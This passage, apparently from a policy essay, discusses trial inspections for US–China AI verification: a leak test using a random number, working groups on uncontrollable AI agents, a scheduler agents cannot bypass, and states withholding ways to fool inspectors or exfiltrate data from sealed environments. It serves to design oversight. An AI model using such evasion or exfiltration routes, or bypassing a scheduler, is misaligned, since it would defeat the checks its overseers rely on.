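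The same trial could test secrecy. One team would put a long random number in the files, and the other would try to learn its first 40 bits from a single inspection. A blind guess would succeed about once in a trillion attempts, and the inspector's one-bit answer could at most double that chance. A correct guess would therefore be strong evidence of a leak, and the leak would reveal only a random number.

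Such a trial would fit what the governments have already discussed, since Bessent has talked about sharing ways to test AI systems. Kimmel advises the two sides to begin with a working group on one or two narrow subjects, as they did with nuclear command and control in 2024. Zhao expects them to start with incident reports, uncontrollable AI agents, and misuse by criminals or other non-state groups. A scheduler that no agent can bypass would be a reasonable subject for engineers working on uncontrollable agents.

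Trial inspections on worthless code would probably go better than real ones. A state that knew a reliable way to fool the inspector, or to get data out of the sealed environment, would have good reason not to use it in a trial, because the other side would then fix the weakness. The organizers could offer prizes to independent researchers from both countries, who gain more by revealing an attack than by keeping it secret, but intelligence agencies would still hold back their best methods.
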